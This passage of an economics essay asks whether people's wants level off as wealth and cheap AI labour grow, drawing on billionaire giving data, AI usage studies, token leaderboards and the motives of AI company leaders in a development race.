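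The same formula would fit someone who saves for her children, if s stood for what she leaves them. Comparing people with and without children can help separate the two motives. Michael Hurd found in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987) that retired Americans with children did not hold on to their wealth any more than those without, which counts against bequests as the main reason for holding on to wealth. But his sample represented ordinary retired people, and very rich parents may think differently. Even for them, making sure their children live well takes a limited amount of money. About $60m invested at 5% would give three children $1m a year each indefinitely. Founding a dynasty, or keeping a large company in the family, can take far more.

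Precaution also explains part of the saving. Nobody knows how long she will live or how much care she will need, and an owner with all her money in one company could lose most of it. But $10m invested at 5% brings in $500,000 a year, enough for very good care in most places, and a billionaire could lose 99% of her fortune and still have $10m. Fear of poverty can therefore explain fortunes in the millions, but hardly those in the billions. The precaution against rivals that Hobbes described may have no such limit.

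Rising asset prices complicate all three explanations. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm and colleagues (2019) used Norwegian records to measure how much households saved at each level of wealth. When they left out capital gains (increases in the value of assets people already owned), rich households saved about the same share of their income as others. When they counted those gains as income and saving, the rich saved much more, mostly because they held on to shares and houses that had gone up in price.

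This makes great wealth weaker evidence of striving than it seems. Someone who founded a company thirty years ago and never sold her shares may have become ten times richer without trying to. She may have kept them because selling would trigger taxes, because she expects them to rise further, or because she seldom thinks about them. The Norwegian data include few people with anywhere near $1bn, but the largest fortunes consist mostly of company shares, so passive growth should matter even more for them.

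Holding on to assets is still a choice, because a person who badly wanted to spend or give away more could sell some every year. A founder who sells shares also gives up votes, so a $10bn stake may matter to her mainly because it lets her decide what the company does. That would be an example of the power Carroll had in mind, and it would explain why some rich people who live modestly never reduce their holdings.

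The saving figures show that personal consumption levels off among the very rich, or at least falls far behind their wealth, but they don't show what the rest of the money is for.

### How much billionaires give away

Rich people may use their wealth to help others, as the argument from abundance predicts. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill tested this with a rough calculation. They put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16tn, which at an assumed real return of 5% would bring in $800bn a year without reducing the capital. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50bn a year, or about 6% of the return and 0.3% of the wealth.

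The answer depends on the return they assume, though not enough to change the picture.

| Assumed real return | Yearly return on $16tn | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $480bn | 10% |
| 5% | $800bn | 6% |
| 8% | $1,280bn | 4% |

Recent returns have been much higher. The anti-inequality charity Oxfam estimated in *Resisting the Rule of the Rich* (2026) that billionaires' wealth rose by $2.5tn in 2025, to $18.3tn. Gifts of $50bn would have been about 2% of that increase. Some of the rise came from people who became billionaires during the year, and one good year for shares is a poor guide to how much anyone can afford to give every year. But with their wealth at $18.3tn, billionaires would have to give about $57bn a year just to maintain the original 6%.

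The estimate of gifts is less certain than the estimate of wealth. Some rich people give anonymously, and money they donate to their own foundations may not reach anyone else for decades. Even if billionaires gave three times the estimate, they would be giving away less than a fifth of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is one test of whether rich people who say they want to give do so. Signers make a moral commitment, with no legal force, to give more than half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, reviewed the pledge in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 original American signers, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after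 inflation. Of the 22 American signers who had died, the institute judged that eight had kept their promise.

The growth figure makes the signers look less generous than they were, because it leaves out anyone who gave away enough to stop being a billionaire. A signer can also give a lot and still get richer. Suppose she has $10bn that earns 5% a year, and gives away $300m annually. Relative to her wealth, she gives almost ten times as much as the average billionaire in Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate. After fifteen years she has given away $4.5bn and owns about $14.3bn. She would have had to give $500m a year to keep her fortune from growing.

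Donors who plan to give in their wills haven't broken the pledge, and some may have good reasons to wait. Their money can grow, and they may learn which causes deserve it most. Waiting also lets them keep control of their companies and the option of never giving. The figure of eight out of 22 suggests that plans to give late are not very reliable, although estates can take years to settle.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that much greater wealth may not raise the share that people give, and add that within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller share than others. This is a problem for the argument from abundance, although people with a very weak concern for others might not give noticeably more even as billionaires. If their concern were fairly strong, they should already be giving most of what they have, and very few people do.

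A billionaire who gives little away may still have stopped wanting more for herself. She may have no cause she cares about and leave her shares where they are, or she may lack the time, because giving away billions well is hard work. AI agents could do much of the research and administration, which would make it easier to tell who had lacked time and who had never wanted to give.

Someone can give away a fortune without their ambition leveling off. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away about $8bn, kept around $2m and lived in a rented flat. His personal wants were clearly limited, but his causes, which included universities, hospitals and peace in Northern Ireland, could have used far more money than he had. Feeney also gave up control of the money, as his foundation spent everything and closed in 2020. Many donors keep some control. The Institute for Policy Studies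 estimates that about four-fifths of what the original Giving Pledge signers gave went to private foundations, where donors can no longer spend the money on themselves but can often still decide how it is used.

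## Whether demand for AI work levels off as it gets cheaper

Lottery winners and founders show what people do when they get more money. AI agents instead give people more labour, at a falling price. If most people want only so much done for them, their use of agents should level off as delegating becomes nearly free. If they keep finding more to ask for, they may spend more on agents than when agents were expensive.

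### Coal, iron and tokens

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would lead Britain to burn more coal. One of his examples was Scottish ironmakers, who cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863. Their total coal use still rose tenfold, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron. Economists call this the rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part of the saving or, as in Scotland, far exceeds it.

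Efficiency wasn't the only cause of the thirtyfold rise. Railways needed iron, and cheap Scottish iron could take customers from other producers, so the rise doesn't show how much more iron any one customer wanted.

The size of the rebound depends on how quickly the value of additional AI work falls as people use more of it. Suppose that a person's marginal utility from AI work is 1/q^ρ, where q is the amount she uses, and that she buys more until her marginal utility equals the price, the same rule that set the stopping points for wealth. A tenfold fall in price then multiplies her use by 10^(1/ρ).

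| Her demand | AI work used after a 90% price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Already met | Same as before | 10% of before |
| ρ = 2 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of before |
| ρ = 1.26 | 6.2 times as much | 62% of before |
| ρ = 1 | 10 times as much | Same as before |
| ρ = 0.6 | 46 times as much | 4.6 times as much |

Use rises in every row except the first, but spending rises only in the last. The first row describes a want that people have already satisfied. For example, hardly anyone wants to file the same tax return twice, however cheap the help becomes. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, found in its June Economic Index report that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They fell sharply on April 16.

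Companies as a group seem to be in the bottom row. They pay for AI by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that tokens have become 90% cheaper since 2023 while companies' spending on AI has gone up, which implies that they now use more than ten times as many. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month.

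This is good evidence of a rebound in token use, but weaker evidence about what people want done. Many companies bought AI for the first time in those years, and today's models can do work that the models of 2023 could not. An agent may also read thousands of pages to finish a job that a chatbot would have answered in a paragraph. Tokens are an input, like the coal in Jevons's example, and nobody publishes a count of the finished work, which corresponds to the iron.

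### What people ask chatbots to do

Most requests to chatbots are modest. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, which found that people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. According to the study's figures in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, about 73% of messages in July 2025 had nothing to do with work, and of those, 29% asked for practical guidance and 24% for information. At work, people mostly wanted help with writing, and usually gave ChatGPT their own text to edit, translate or criticise.

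Non-work messages to ChatGPT grew about eightfold in the year to July 2025, and work messages grew more than threefold. ChatGPT also gained many users in that time, so these totals don't show whether the typical person kept asking for more.

Some of the demand also depends on daily life. Anthropic found that people ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and for sleep advice most often around 5 a.m. People will keep making these requests as long as they cook and lie awake, but a cheaper chatbot doesn't increase the number of dinners they need to make.

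Other uses may keep appearing, as new goods do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website fell from 24% of traffic in late 2025 to 19% three months later. Existing users could be finding new things to ask for, or new kinds of users could be bringing different needs.

A weekday request may reflect an employer's goals more than those of the person who types it. In Anthropic's data, the share of personal conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask less about slide decks and business letters and more about emotional support, medical questions and investments. Conversations about starting a business also peak at weekends. Among people who use Claude for programming, the tasks that grow most at weekends include games, AI agent design and automated trading. So in their own time, most people ask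 for help with ordinary life, and some work on plans that could grow without limit.

### People who can delegate for free

Agents are a better test than chatbots because they can take over a whole task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic thinks its models could already work alone for longer than people let them.

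Newer data show people handing over much larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. During December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave it at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. During May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated the hours, and the sample was small and included only people who had let OpenAI train on their data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

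The study also covers OpenAI's own staff, who have no limit on how much AI they use and don't pay for it. They are the closest example so far of people who can delegate for free. The first row of the table covers people who use either ChatGPT or Codex, and the other two rows cover only Codex users.

| June 2026 | OpenAI staff | Business customers | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex | Nearly all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
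| Never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Used stored instructions for a repeated task | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The median employee who used Codex on June 11 had agents running for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop.

The median of 2.5 hours is much lower than we would expect if wants had no limit and only price held people back. But people also need attention to think of each task, explain it and check the result, and someone who runs out of attention may look just like someone who has run out of things to ask for. An agent that needed less explaining and checking would help to distinguish the two.

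Use had not levelled off either. The median worker in every job function at OpenAI generated at least ten times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than fifty times as many. Daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by 88% in about two months. Lighter users added fewer hours, but their running time grew by a larger percentage, so the typical employee was still far from any limit.

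OpenAI's staff are unusual because they know the tools well, their employer encourages them to use agents for everything, and they are trying to build better AI, an aim with no obvious end. A recruiter there may keep asking agents for lists of candidates because the company keeps growing, but want only a recipe from AI at home.

### Whether a request has an end point

None of these studies reports what share of requests have a clear end point. The closest figures come from Anthropic, which could identify a concrete output, such as an explanation, a document or an app, in 93% of conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classed only 7.7% of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions as having no clear goal.

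A clear goal can be open-ended, as in "Make this portfolio earn as much as possible", and a session without a clear goal may be somebody idly trying out the software. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that over 90% of requests are finite. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit, though the company could not tell whether the trades were real. The study gives no figure for how common such aims are.

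Most of what people do in a session looks finite. In the Claude Code study, a typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work, and people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over most of a job first and then ask for smaller corrections until they are satisfied. Then they may start another job.

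The logs can't show why people start another task. An owner who wants the largest company in the market would appear in them as someone who finished several separate tasks. A reader of the logs could also mistake a task that never ends for a sign of unlimited ambition. Some of the most autonomous agents in Anthropic's data watched email for urgent business messages or checked that computer systems were still running. The person who set up such an agent may only want to answer her customers on time.

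The data also leave out the agents most likely to have standing goals. The Claude Code study covers only sessions in which a person and the agent take turns, and Anthropic says the excluded use is a substantial share of the total. Johnston and colleagues also excluded batch jobs when measuring running times. A company that has thousands of agents working to raise its sales without anyone typing prompts could therefore be missing from the figures that would best show open-ended aims.

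### What workers do with the time they save

Many people have hardly begun to delegate work to AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Another 21% used it less often but at least a few times a year, and 47% used it more rarely or never. Daily use was 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in most industries.

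This low use is poor evidence that most people have few wants. Only 49% of employees said their organisation had brought in AI, and 26% said it had explained a clear plan for doing so. Someone who stocks shelves may also want many things done that chatbots can't do.

The time savings are even more concentrated. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Nine percent of workers estimated that they saved eight hours or more a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Because 45% of workers use AI at least monthly, about one user in five saves that much.

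Keynes expected people to take such savings as leisure. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found little sign of this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye spent eight months observing work there, and the study also drew on more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, in an interview for the university, that employees took on tasks that would once have gone to a colleague or been left undone. They sent instructions to AI tools during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several things at once, with agents running in the background during meetings.

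Nobody had to order them to do this. Ye said people enjoyed the momentum and feeling able to do more, although many felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. This resembles Anderson and colleagues' finding that people who felt surer of success wanted more status. But Ye also described a ratchet in which people produce more, others come to expect it, and the extra effort becomes the standard. An employee in this position may keep finding work for her agents without wanting any of the results for herself.

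Observing one technology company can't show how common this is. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), as Johnston and colleagues summarise it, workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. A tool that speeds up email may create fewer opportunities for extra work than an agent that can build an app. Surveys of users tend to support Ye's account. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 82% said AI had widened the scope of their work.

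The Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees in 2026, and Rogelberg reports that half of them were not putting the time they saved into other strategic projects. Some may have been resting, and others may not have known what to do with the time, since 66% had received little or no guidance. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports from a Gallup survey that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in how much mental effort their work takes.

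An employee who finishes early usually can't go home early, so she may do more work just because she has to be there. People who set their own hours are better evidence of how much people want to work. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that bosses say AI has shortened their day, while most ordinary workers disagree. Bosses may be taking some of the time they save as leisure because they can, or they may just be keener to praise AI. Just over half of the people in Anthropic's survey hoped that within ten years AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time, which suggests that many would work less if their employers let them.

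### Competing to use the most AI

In early 2026 some technology workers began using AI just to increase their usage. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that ranked Meta's 250 heaviest users of tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leader used 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4m and was roughly 400 times the average for the company's about 85,000 employees. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

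Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon employees also ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard, although it wasn't clear that a high rank earned them much beyond approval.

These cases come close to showing that status directly raises demand, because the extra tokens did nothing except raise an employee's rank. The employees resemble the chiefs who burned blankets to outdo their rivals, except that the employer paid for the tokens. Rivals in the earlier two-person contest eventually stop because each further bid takes some effort. Leaving an agent running overnight takes an employee almost no effort, so she has little reason to stop while a colleague is close behind.

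Money and job security probably mattered as well, at least at Meta. Managers there had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the company had begun offering its best performers bonuses of 200% or more. An employee could reasonably have inflated her token use to protect her job. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, already had high standing without the leaderboard, and neither was in its top 250.

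OpenAI has a leaderboard too, and the person at the top used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Some of the growth that Johnston and colleagues found among OpenAI's staff could therefore come from rivalry, so their token counts may overstate how much work the staff wanted done.

This kind of demand can disappear quickly. The Meta employee who built Claudeonomics took it down two days after the press reported on it, and Rogelberg writes that the companies scrapped their tracking once staff began giving agents useless tasks. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a programming agent called Devin, would rather rank engineers by how much they produce. Engineers would then have no reason to give agents useless tasks, but they would still want more agents whenever the colleagues they compete with got more.

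## The people who direct the most AI

Meta's staff could use tokens just to climb a leaderboard only because someone had decided to pay for the computing power. Few people make decisions on that scale, and they are not a random sample of humanity. If people who feel they have enough tend to leave contests for wealth and power, while those who want more stay in, people with open-ended goals will direct a share of AI far larger than their share of the population, even if they are rare.

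### Who stays in the contest

This can happen without anyone's wants growing. Suppose a hundred people have $1m each and all earn the same return after inflation. Ninety spend their returns every year, and the other ten reinvest theirs.

| Return | The ten's share at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until they own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 56% | 94% | 45 |
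| 10% | 10% | 43% | 93% | 99.9% | 23 |
| 30% | 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8 |

The ninety never get poorer, and they always have more to spend than the ten. At a return of 30%, the shift would take less than a decade, but a return that high would probably require AI to make the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

In Forethought's essay on labor, Trammell applies similar reasoning to status. People who compete for status by paying for useless monuments or entourages use up their money, while people who compete for a place on the list of the world's richest keep theirs. Trammell therefore expects wealth to concentrate among those who compete "in investment". He thinks two people trying to own more than each other could in principle drive the share of income that goes to owners rather than workers to 100%, if machines could build more machines without human labor. Both rivals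 could then put everything their machines produced into more machines, until the rest of the economy was tiny by comparison. He adds that a single person who always wanted more capital could have the same effect.

But the example sorts people by how much they spend, not by how much they want. A founder who feels she has enough and keeps all her shares is also reinvesting everything, so her wealth grows as fast as the most driven investor's if their returns are equal. Selection through saving therefore fills the top of the ranking with people who spend little of what they have, some of whom may not have open-ended goals. Selection through work is better evidence of such goals, because a contented person is more likely to stop founding companies than to start selling shares.

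Heirs can undo much of the concentration. Suppose fortunes change hands every thirty years, and one heir in ten reinvests, whatever the parents did. With a 5% return, the reinvestors' share rises to about 32% by the end of each generation and then drops back to 10%. With a 30% return, it passes 99% within one generation, so inheritance would come too late to make much difference.

Taxes slow the process too. If a tax takes 40% of all returns, a 5% return becomes 3%, and the ten need 74 years instead of 45 to own half. Giving away 40% of their returns would slow the reinvestors just as much, though billionaires as a group seem to give away closer to 6%.

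Luck may matter more than either. If one of the ninety spenders happens to make $1bn from early shares in a company, then after 45 years she has about 85% of the group's wealth, and the ten careful reinvestors have under 8%. The largest AI fortunes look more like hers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts the stake of each of Anthropic's seven founders at about 240 million shares. At the November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20bn. The founders reached that sum in about six years, whereas $1m growing at 5% a year would take about two centuries. They had to start a company and stay with it, which probably selects for ambition more than thrift does, but many equally ambitious founders ended up with nothing.

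### A ranking that nobody can climb

AI could also lock in today's ranking by making it easier to turn money into results. Rich people have trouble doing this now because able people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often more attached to their work than to their pay. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money, yet SpaceX left it far behind. If AI systems could do almost any job better than people, money would buy talent directly, because anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of the best engineer. An investor could use AI systems to start and run a hundred companies without looking for a hundred founders.

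People without capital would then lose their usual way to move up, which is to be very good at some kind of work. Politics might be a partial exception, since voters may insist on human politicians. A basic income could make everyone comfortable without changing anyone's rank. Large reductions in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states, so on this argument governments are unlikely to choose to change the ranking.

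If this is right, most people's ambition might well level off because they had no way to pursue it, not because they had enough. Anderson and colleagues found that people want high status more when they are confident of getting it, so people with no prospects might come to want less. The few who owned a lot would still have strong reasons to compete with one another.

The argument is hard to reconcile with the selection example, in which patient people overtake richer ones. Someone who starts with $1m and reinvests all the returns overtakes someone who has $1bn and spends all the returns, but this takes about 142 years at a 5% return and 26 years at 30%. The ranking is much less likely to change between people who save at the same rate, or between owners and people with no capital, who have nothing to reinvest. All of this assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work, including judging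 which companies are worth starting.

### Directing more than one owns

The head of an AI company directs far more than they own. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800bn of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company published before selling shares. That is about forty times the value of chief executive Dario Amodei's stake. If Amodei gave away all his shares but kept his job, he would still direct nearly as much AI as before.

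Boards have the formal power to take that job away. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Removal is harder because employees and investors may want the leader back, and because founders increasingly keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually lets founders keep voting control, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

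Investors also help to choose who leads AI companies. Someone who wants a company of a comfortable size is unlikely to raise the billions needed to train a leading AI model, however talented she is. The heads of these companies have therefore been selected several times for having large aims, but we can't tell from this what those aims are. At least four motives could keep such a person going.

| What she wants | When she would have enough | What would be evidence of it |
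|---|---|---|
| Money | When it covers everything she wants to buy | She objects to giving it away |
| Control | When nobody can overrule or dismiss her, or perhaps never | She gives up money to keep votes |
| A mission | When it is complete, if it can be | She is glad when a rival achieves it |
| To stop a rival from winning | When no dangerous rival can win | She slows down once her rivals do |

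### Musk and a quarter of the votes

Musk, who runs Tesla as well as SpaceX, has been unusually explicit about control. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give him up to 12% of the company's shares over ten years. According to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025), he will receive all of it only if Tesla's market value rises from about $1tn to $8.5tn and its yearly earnings, before interest, tax and similar items, rise from $13bn to $400bn. Tesla must also deliver a million robots and a million robotaxis. At the target value, 12% of the company would be worth about $1tn.

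Two weeks before the vote, Musk told investors that the award was not for spending. His main concern, as Electrek (2025) quotes it, was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He wanted strong influence over the robots but not control. According to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Terrorists’ May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk’s Trillionaire Status*, he wanted a mid-20s percentage of the voting power. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) gives his upper limit as "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

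Taken at face value, this is a limited ambition. Musk had also asked for about 25% of the votes in January 2024, so his target had not changed in 21 months. He said then that he would accept shares with extra votes instead, but had been told that Tesla could no longer issue them. That fits a wish for control better than a wish for money. However, he was asking shareholders for $1tn, which gave him an obvious reason to say that he didn't care about the money. Fortune (2025) calculated that his stake could rise from 13% to nearly 29%, somewhat more than he had asked for. A fixed percentage can also go with an open-ended aim, because a quarter of the votes in a company with a million robots gives a person much more influence than a quarter of the votes in a carmaker.

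The award is more informative about the shareholders. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, defended it in remarks that Tesla filed with regulators, saying that Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". Laura Montoya, New Mexico's state treasurer, called it unconscionable to offer the world's richest man so much to stay at a company he had already damaged. Shareholders still approved it with over 75% of the votes. They were offering an enormous sum for growth, so a chief executive who felt that Tesla was already large enough would have gained nothing from the offer.

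### Emails and a diary

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The exhibits in the case, which went to trial in 2026, are less guarded than remarks to investors because the people involved wrote most of them to one another or to themselves, years before the lawsuit. However, lawyers on each side picked the exhibits that helped their client.

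In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI, which now leads much of the race to develop AI, was founded partly to keep Google from winning it.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a profit-making company, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. They told Musk that he had said he didn't want to control the most advanced AI, but that the negotiation had shown "absolute control is extremely important to you". They feared that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose, though Musk had written that his control would be temporary. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the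 title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AI was truly his primary motivation. The email is good evidence that Sutskever and Brockman were worried, but their reading of a tense negotiation doesn't establish what Musk or Altman wanted.

Brockman's diary from that year includes the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" It is one of the few places in the record where a founder names a finite sum. He may have wondered about $1bn in private without working toward it, and other entries from the same period are about the mission and whether Musk should be in charge.

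OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, also says that he told its founders in 2017 that he needed $80bn to build a self-sustaining city on Mars. If that account is accurate, he once thought a fixed sum would be enough for his mission. In June 2026 he became the first person with a fortune of $1tn, more than twelve times that sum, and he kept trying to increase it. The city may cost far more than he first thought, and most of his fortune is in shares, which he can't sell in large numbers without losing votes and probably lowering their price. He may also have had other aims all along. The size of his fortune doesn't show which explanation is right, because it depends on what investors will pay for his companies as well as on how hard he tries to increase it.

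### Giving away money and keeping votes

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. After the company went public, the pledge was worth about $112bn. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledge isn't legally binding and that the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. The terms of the share sale lock up some of their shares for about six months and the rest for up to a year, so nobody can yet judge whether they will keep their word.

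If they do, each will still have about $4bn, which would provide $200m a year at a 5% return. They would be giving up money they could hardly spend on themselves. That is consistent with having enough, and also with wanting a great deal for other people. Amodei's stated reason is that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society".

The pledge doesn't cover control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A company that the founders own together holds this share, so each founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to vote it. This separates money from control more cleanly than Tesla's award does, because the founders have offered to give up money while arranging to keep control.

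The founders also accepted limits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. That share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so he thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. They may want the votes to protect the mission from investors who care only about profit, or to be in charge, and either motive would lead to the same share structure.

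### A six-week delay

The clearest candidate for restraint came on November 30, 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its models' alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the six-week pause very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

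*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what this would achieve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait, because the previous model is only slightly worse.

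These estimates measure the delay's effect on the world, but what Anthropic stood to lose is better evidence about its motives. A company could lose its lead through a six-week delay even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous AI arrived, since competitors would keep going. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But stronger security protects the company's most valuable property, so a firm interested only in profit might also have accepted part of the delay.

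Critics think Anthropic is still racing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when only stopping is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's theory that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that to do this, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

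Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says that his theory works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that the theory means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The mission he describes, which includes curing most major diseases, could use almost any amount of AI. Even if it needed only a limited amount, his fear of who else might win would keep him building.

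### Racing without ambition

Fear of a rival can make someone with modest wants act as if nothing would ever be enough. Suppose the heads of two AI companies can each race or go slowly. The modest leader gains nothing from winning and wants only a safe outcome in which her rival doesn't dominate. The ambitious leader likes winning for its own sake. The table gives each leader's utility.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
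|---|---|---|
| Modest leader goes slowly | 10 | 0 |
| Modest leader races | 9 | 4 |
| Ambitious leader goes slowly | 10 | 0 |
| Ambitious leader races | 12 | 4 |

The ambitious leader races whatever her rival does, while the modest leader would rather go slowly if her rival does, but races if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will. With several competitors, a little distrust of each is enough to pass that threshold. If she has five, and each is 95% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one races is about 23%. One ambitious leader, or even the suspicion of one, can therefore lead a whole industry to race.

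*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. By Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, and thinks most measures to slow frontier AI development are useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

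When Amodei (2026) proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea within a day, according to Parekh, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. We would expect modest leaders caught in a race to endorse a slowdown. But ambitious leaders would also support a binding agreement, because going slowly together is worth 10 to them and racing together only 4. After signing, a modest leader would keep the agreement as long as she trusted the others to, while an ambitious one would break it whenever she thought she could do so unnoticed.

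A long, secure lead would also test a leader's motives. A leader who feared only that a dangerous rival might win could then slow down, while one who wanted to win by as much as possible would carry on. The leading companies are only a few months apart, so none of them has had to make this choice yet.
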